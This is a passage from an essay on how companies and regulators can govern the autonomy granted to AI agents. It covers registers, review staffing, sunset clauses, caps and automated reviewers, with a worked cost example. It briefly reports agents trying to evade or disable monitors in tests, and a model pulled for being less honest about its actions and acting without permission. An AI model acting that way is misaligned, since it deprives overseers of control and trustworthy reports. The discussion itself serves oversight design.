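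Rules also tend to favor large companies. A $200,000 audit takes 0.02% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in sales and 4% from one with $5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it easier to comply than a new competitor would, which is a reason to examine the rules they propose carefully, but not to reject them. Exempting small companies, as California partly does, reduces their burden but may also exempt a careless company that the rule was needed to restrain.

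American and European competition law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output or choice, and a joint cap on how much autonomy each company may sell looks much like such an agreement. A good motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Companies take less legal risk if they agree on how to test agents, publish the method, and let each company decide what to launch. If there is to be a cap for the whole industry, a legislature should set it.

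Customers can also leave for a supplier that no rule covers. If A and B both review but each loses customers worth $25,000 a year to an outside supplier, the joint gain of $20,000 in the middle row becomes a loss of $5,000. Chinese models were already popular with international developers before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, so customers could realistically switch. Amodei's proposals include tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would slow some outside suppliers but do little about models that anyone can already download. Customers are less likely to leave if they need a local contract, support staff or someone to sue when an agent pays the wrong person.

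### Which remedies need coordination most

A remedy needs coordination if a company would lose much business by adopting it alone. The ranking below runs from the remedy that needs the least coordination to the one that needs the most. It is a judgment based on the payoff table, not a measured result.

| Remedy | What a company loses by adopting it alone |
|---|---|
| Reversible launches | Little at launch, since customers get the same feature, though preparation costs money |
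| Full reviews | Staff time, and sales only if the company trims or withdraws grants afterwards |
| Sunset clauses | Some customers who want a permanent feature, unless the company can promise them a result instead |
| Autonomy budgets | Sales whenever the cap blocks a grant that rivals are free to make |

Preparing to reverse a launch may even help a company compete, because it can then try grants of autonomy that would otherwise be too risky. A full review that ends in approval also loses a company almost no sales. But the competitive ratchet makes it hard to actually reverse a launch, so the ranking applies to adopting a remedy and not to every decision that follows from it.

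Of these reviews, autonomy budgets most need coordination between companies, but they are also the hardest to coordinate. Companies have no common unit for a joint cap, and competition law makes it risky for them to negotiate a cap together. A company can still set its own cap high enough that it rarely blocks a valuable grant of autonomy, or apply the cap only to permissions where an incident would cost the company more than the sales it loses by withholding them. A law could help by requiring every developer to publish its cap and report each time it exceeds it, so that rivals and customers could see which developers were keeping to their caps.

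## Could a product organization under competitive pressure run these reviews?

A company can publish a cap on autonomy and still break it every month if the people who want to launch also decide on exceptions. Whether any of the four remedies works therefore depends on how the company divides authority, what it rewards managers for, and how many reviewers it has.

### Who keeps the register and who can refuse

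Somebody outside the product teams should keep the register of grants. Each entry needs an owner, an expiry date, the grant's points and the earlier setting to restore. Meta (2025) describes a central catalog that links code files and data tables to their owners, so that a privacy problem can be assigned to a particular person. The support company's register could fit on one page.

The most detailed public model for the other powers is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against Facebook (now Meta). The FTC, which enforces US consumer-protection law, accused Facebook of breaking an earlier order by deceiving users about privacy. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and 20 years of new rules (FTC, 2019). The middle column below summarizes the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

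| Question | Facebook's order | The support company |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a review? | Every new or modified product, service or practice, before launch | Every grant, before launch |
| What goes on record? | The decision and the safeguards; for material risks, also the safeguards the company rejected and why | The same |
| Who sees the record? | The chief executive and an outside assessor, every quarter | The chief executive and the board, every quarter |
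| Who can remove the people in charge? | Only a majority of an independent board committee | Only the board |
| Who checks the reviewers? | The assessor, who may not rely mainly on management's word | Someone outside the product teams, using logs |

The order requires Facebook to record the "decision or recommendation" from each review, which leaves unclear whether a product head could treat a rejection as advice. In 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger rule, under which Meta could not release anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. The support company could choose a rule between these two, in which its committee's refusal would stand unless the executive in charge of exceptions overruled it in writing, with a reason and an end date. The board would see every such case. The head of product should have no say in the reviewers' pay.

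The order also contains versions of two of the remedies. Facebook must assess the risks in each area of its operations every year, which resembles a full review without a fixed baseline. Outside app developers lose access to users' data unless they certify each year what they use it for, which is a sunset clause.

It is hard to tell how well all this has worked. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) describes a review that delayed the launch of a grant program for small businesses in Europe until the company had validated its safeguards. But in July 2021 the assessor reported "gaps and weaknesses" and concluded that substantial additional work was necessary, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) had put more weight on the company's progress and cooperation. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about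 the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* alleges that Meta didn't fully comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023) points out that heavy redactions hide what the gaps were. In November 2026 Meta was still disputing the FTC's authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The assessor did at least find faults that the public would not have learned about from Facebook.

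ExxonMobil's experience is more relevant because its reviewers decide how much autonomy an agent may have. Zheng and colleagues report that the company's general AI review process, with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard of projects, had run for two years before the company added autonomy levels. They describe two agents that ExxonMobil deployed one autonomy level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and people supervise it because a bad repair could corrupt other systems. The other only advises oil-field engineers. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many projects the process delayed or refused. ExxonMobil also uses these agents itself, so it faces less pressure than a company that sells them.

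### Launch targets and bonuses

Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents and interviews. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to put privacy first. Meta's *Privacy progress update*, however, calls privacy a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. Both accounts can be true, and a manager's behavior will depend on whether launch speed or privacy decides her promotion.

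Suppose a manager gets a $10,000 bonus for launching the refund grant described earlier on time, and the grant loses the company $2,000 a month. She keeps the bonus anyway. The company could instead pay half of it at the grant's first renewal, once it knows more about the harm. It should judge that harm from samples drawn by someone other than the manager.

Revenue can also weaken enforcement after a launch. The FTC alleged that Facebook often based its decisions to enforce its rules against app developers on whether it benefited financially from those developers. A company could be just as lenient with the agent permissions that earn it the most money.

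### How many reviewers?

Suppose a larger company has 120 live grants. If each expires every six months and a renewal takes three person-days, the reviews take

120 × 2 × 3 = 720 days a year,

or about 3.3 reviewers at 220 working days each. It would be cheaper to sort the grants by risk. If the company reviews 20 high-risk grants twice a year for five days each, and the other 100 every two years for one day each, the reviews take

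(20 × 2 × 5) + (100 × ½ × 1) = 250 days a year,

or about 1.1 reviewers. At $600 a day, the company saves $282,000 a year.

The organization can lose that money if it sorts the grants badly. Suppose a grant on the low-risk list develops a fault that costs $5,000 a month until a review finds it. With reviews every six months, the fault lasts three months on average. With reviews every two years, it lasts twelve and costs $45,000 more, so the saving covers about six such faults a year. But a one-day review is also less thorough. If it finds the fault only half the time, the fault lasts 36 months on average and costs $165,000 more than it would with six-monthly reviews, so the saving covers fewer than two a year.

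The team that wants a grant shouldn't decide which list it goes on. The Facebook order avoids this by naming some products that always need a fuller report, such as those for minors or those using health or financial data. An AI company could name permissions in the same way, though a fixed list will miss some dangerous combinations. It could also give the five-day review to ten low-risk grants picked at random each year, which would add 50 days of work. If five of the 100 low-risk grants belong on the other list, the sample has a 42% chance of including at least one in a single year and about an 80% chance over three years.

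Large companies have far more to review. Meta reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month according to its *Investing in Privacy* (2024), and 1,800 according to its later progress update. Meta doesn't say how long a review takes, but if each took one reviewer three days, 1,800 a month would need about 295 full-time reviewers.

### Meta's automated reviews

In 2025 Meta began to automate most of this work. Allyn and Bond reported that it planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, an update couldn't reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and requirements. The team then checks for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but usually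 only if the product team asks them to.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which makes its claim about low-risk decisions less reassuring. In a fuller version of its statement, published in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, Meta presented the change as the natural result of a maturing program.

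That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk teams. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would keep reviewing high-risk and novel ones. The affected teams seem to have been responsible for complying with the FTC settlement, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

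Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, gives a more favorable account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He writes that AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check it, and that the system catches problems while engineers are still writing code. Catching them that early is an advantage over a review just before launch. But he doesn't say whether the experts check each decision before launch or audit some afterwards, and an audit after launch can only find mistakes that users have already been exposed to. He also gives no error rate.

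A year earlier, Protti (2025) had claimed in *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* that Meta's privacy infrastructure helps it ship products faster. If so, reviews don't have to put a company at a disadvantage. The speed probably comes from building standard safeguards once and reusing them. An AI company could do the same with spending limits and off-switches.

### How independent is an AI reviewer?

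AI can clearly do some of the work. It can compare an agent's actual permissions with the register every night, which would be tedious for a person, and it can draft the evidence for a renewal. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own research systems. This raises few questions about independence because a person can check whether a reported attack works, whereas an AI reviewer's approval of a grant produces no such result to check.

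Suppose 20 of 100 proposed grants are bad, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them without rejecting any good ones. If a person reviews all 100 separately and is equally good, about one bad grant gets past both. If the person looks only at the grants the AI flagged, the four bad ones it missed get through. An audit of five of the 84 approved grants has a 22% chance of including any of those four.

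Instant decisions also make it easy to try again after a rejection. If a reworded questionnaire has a 20% chance of getting a bad grant approved, a team that submits five versions has a 67% chance of getting it approved at least once. The company should therefore record every attempt, and the reviewers rather than the product teams should write the AI's instructions.

The Facebook order bars the human assessor from basing findings primarily on management's assertions, and that seems a good standard for an AI reviewer too. An AI that reads only a team's questionnaire relies almost entirely on the team's assertions, so it also needs the logs and the permission settings. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent it reviews, both may overlook the same trick.

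A company can test both its AI and human reviewers by planting grants with known faults. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested its monitors in a similar way in October 2026, using recorded and simulated incidents that included agents trying to evade or disable them. People should still make the final decision on high-risk grants, because someone has to be answerable for the agent's total autonomy.

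### Shorter tests, then longer delays

AI companies have cut safety work under competitive pressure before. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its new model o3. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former employee objected that the company tested intermediate versions of models instead of the ones it released.

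OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Both points are reasonable, and six months of testing isn't necessarily better than one month. But automation doesn't shorten the wait for problems that appear only after long use, such as those OpenAI later found in its long-running model.

By late 2026 the leading companies were accepting delays again. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and it admits that these new requirements slow releases. It also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks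 without asking permission. OpenAI therefore gave up a launch partly because the model acted with too much autonomy.

Besides postponing its next training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and set a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't penalize the company's caution that day, but it had been public for less than two weeks and its share price was volatile, so the rise doesn't show that they reward caution.

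So a company under pressure can slow down. But these delays came after the attack on Hugging Face, when customers, regulators and rivals were all paying attention. They also involved new models, whose release dates people notice. Nobody outside the support company would notice if it skipped the review of a higher refund limit, so its reviews need to take little enough effort that it keeps doing them in years without a major incident.

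### Comparing the four remedies

The entries below are judgments, since nobody seems to have tested the four remedies side by side.

| | Full reviews | Autonomy budgets | Sunset clauses | Reversible launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Several days of combined testing each time | An estimate for every launch and a running total | Reviewers' time, which grows with the number of grants | Staff for the fallback, rehearsals and staged release |
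| Delay to launches | Little, unless the review finds a problem | The most, once the cap is full | None for new grants, though old ones may lapse | Days to months in each stage |
| Resistance to gaming | Good if teams can't reset the baseline | Poor if teams supply unchecked estimates | Poor if owners can move the date or renew without evidence | Good if rehearsals are real, poor if teams only tick a box |
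| Need for measurement | High | Highest | Moderate | Lowest, apart from triggers for withdrawal |
| Likely opponents | Product heads, who may lose features they have launched | Sales staff and managers with launch targets | Owners of old grants, and staff who manage customers' accounts | Finance and operations, which pay for staff who are seldom needed |

Different people oppose each remedy, which helps a company that wants to combine them. A finance director who dislikes paying for a manual fallback may welcome a cap on expected losses. Chief executives' positions are harder to predict, because they answer for both growth and incidents.

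### A minimum program for the support agent

A small company could start with five rules:

1. One reviewer outside the product teams keeps the register and the fixed baseline.
2. The reviewer checks every launch against a cap of $15,000 in expected monthly harm.
3. Grants that pay out money, edit accounts or start other agents need a test alongside all existing grants and a working off-switch. They expire after six months.
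4. The company holds a full review every six months.
5. An executive who isn't responsible for growth may allow exceptions for up to 30 days, and the board sees each one.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the support agent's twelve launches. Each launch would still raise expected harm by 10% as proposed, and a trimmed launch is assumed to raise it by 3%.

| Launch | Decision | Expected harm that month (start = 1) |
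|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine replies | Approved | 1.10 |
| 2. Refunds up to $50 | Delayed a month, because the off-switch failed its test | 1.10 |
| 3. Complaints | Approved, and launch 2 goes live too | 1.33 |
| 4. Refunds up to $500 | Trimmed to $200 | 1.37 |
| 5. Account edits | Trimmed, with no changes to payment details | 1.41 |
| 6. Overnight running | Held, because it would bring harm to 1.55 | 1.41 |
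| 7. Cancels and replaces orders | Approved after the full review makes room | 1.41 |
| 8. Writes to customers first | Trimmed to delivery notices | 1.45 |
| 9. Sub-agents | Held, because it would bring harm to 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 10. Sub-agents' refunds | Held, because it depends on launch 9 | 1.45 |
| 11. Credit for late deliveries | Trimmed to $10 | 1.50 |
| 12. Disputes | Held, because it would bring harm to 1.65 | 1.50 |

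The test at launch 5 finds the redirected refund before any fraudster does. In month 6, the full review finds that complaints cause the most errors and save little time, so staff take them back. That makes room for one new grant, so the company has to choose between replacing orders and running overnight. In month 9, the head of payments sends her renewal evidence nine days late, and the refund limit drops to $50 until the reviewers finish. She will be annoyed, but the program survives only if nobody restores the limit for her before then.

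If a launch check takes one day, a combined test four, a renewal five and a full review ten, the year's work comes to 63 days, less than a third of one reviewer's time. At $600 a day, that costs about $38,000. The program reduces the year's expected harm from about $235,000 to about $165,000, leaving out fraud that exploits combinations of grants. It therefore saves around $32,000, minus whatever the company would have earned from the launches it held, trimmed or took back. If those launches were worth more than $32,000, the company could raise the cap, but a named person would have to take responsibility for the decision.

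The program also misses a risk at launch 7. Replacing an order isn't on the list of high-risk permissions, so nobody tests it in combination with account edits. A fraudster changes the delivery address on customers' accounts and has the agent send replacement orders to him, which costs the company $3,000 a month. Actual harm has passed the cap, although the total recorded in the register is $14,100. Reviewers find the fraud in month 10, when the permission to edit accounts comes up for renewal and they test it with every permission granted since. By then the company has lost $12,000.

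The program could miss rarer harms. Suppose the agent includes another customer's address in one conversation in 50,000, or about five times a year. If staff reread 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations in each four-week period, there is roughly a 77% chance that they would see no cases in a year.
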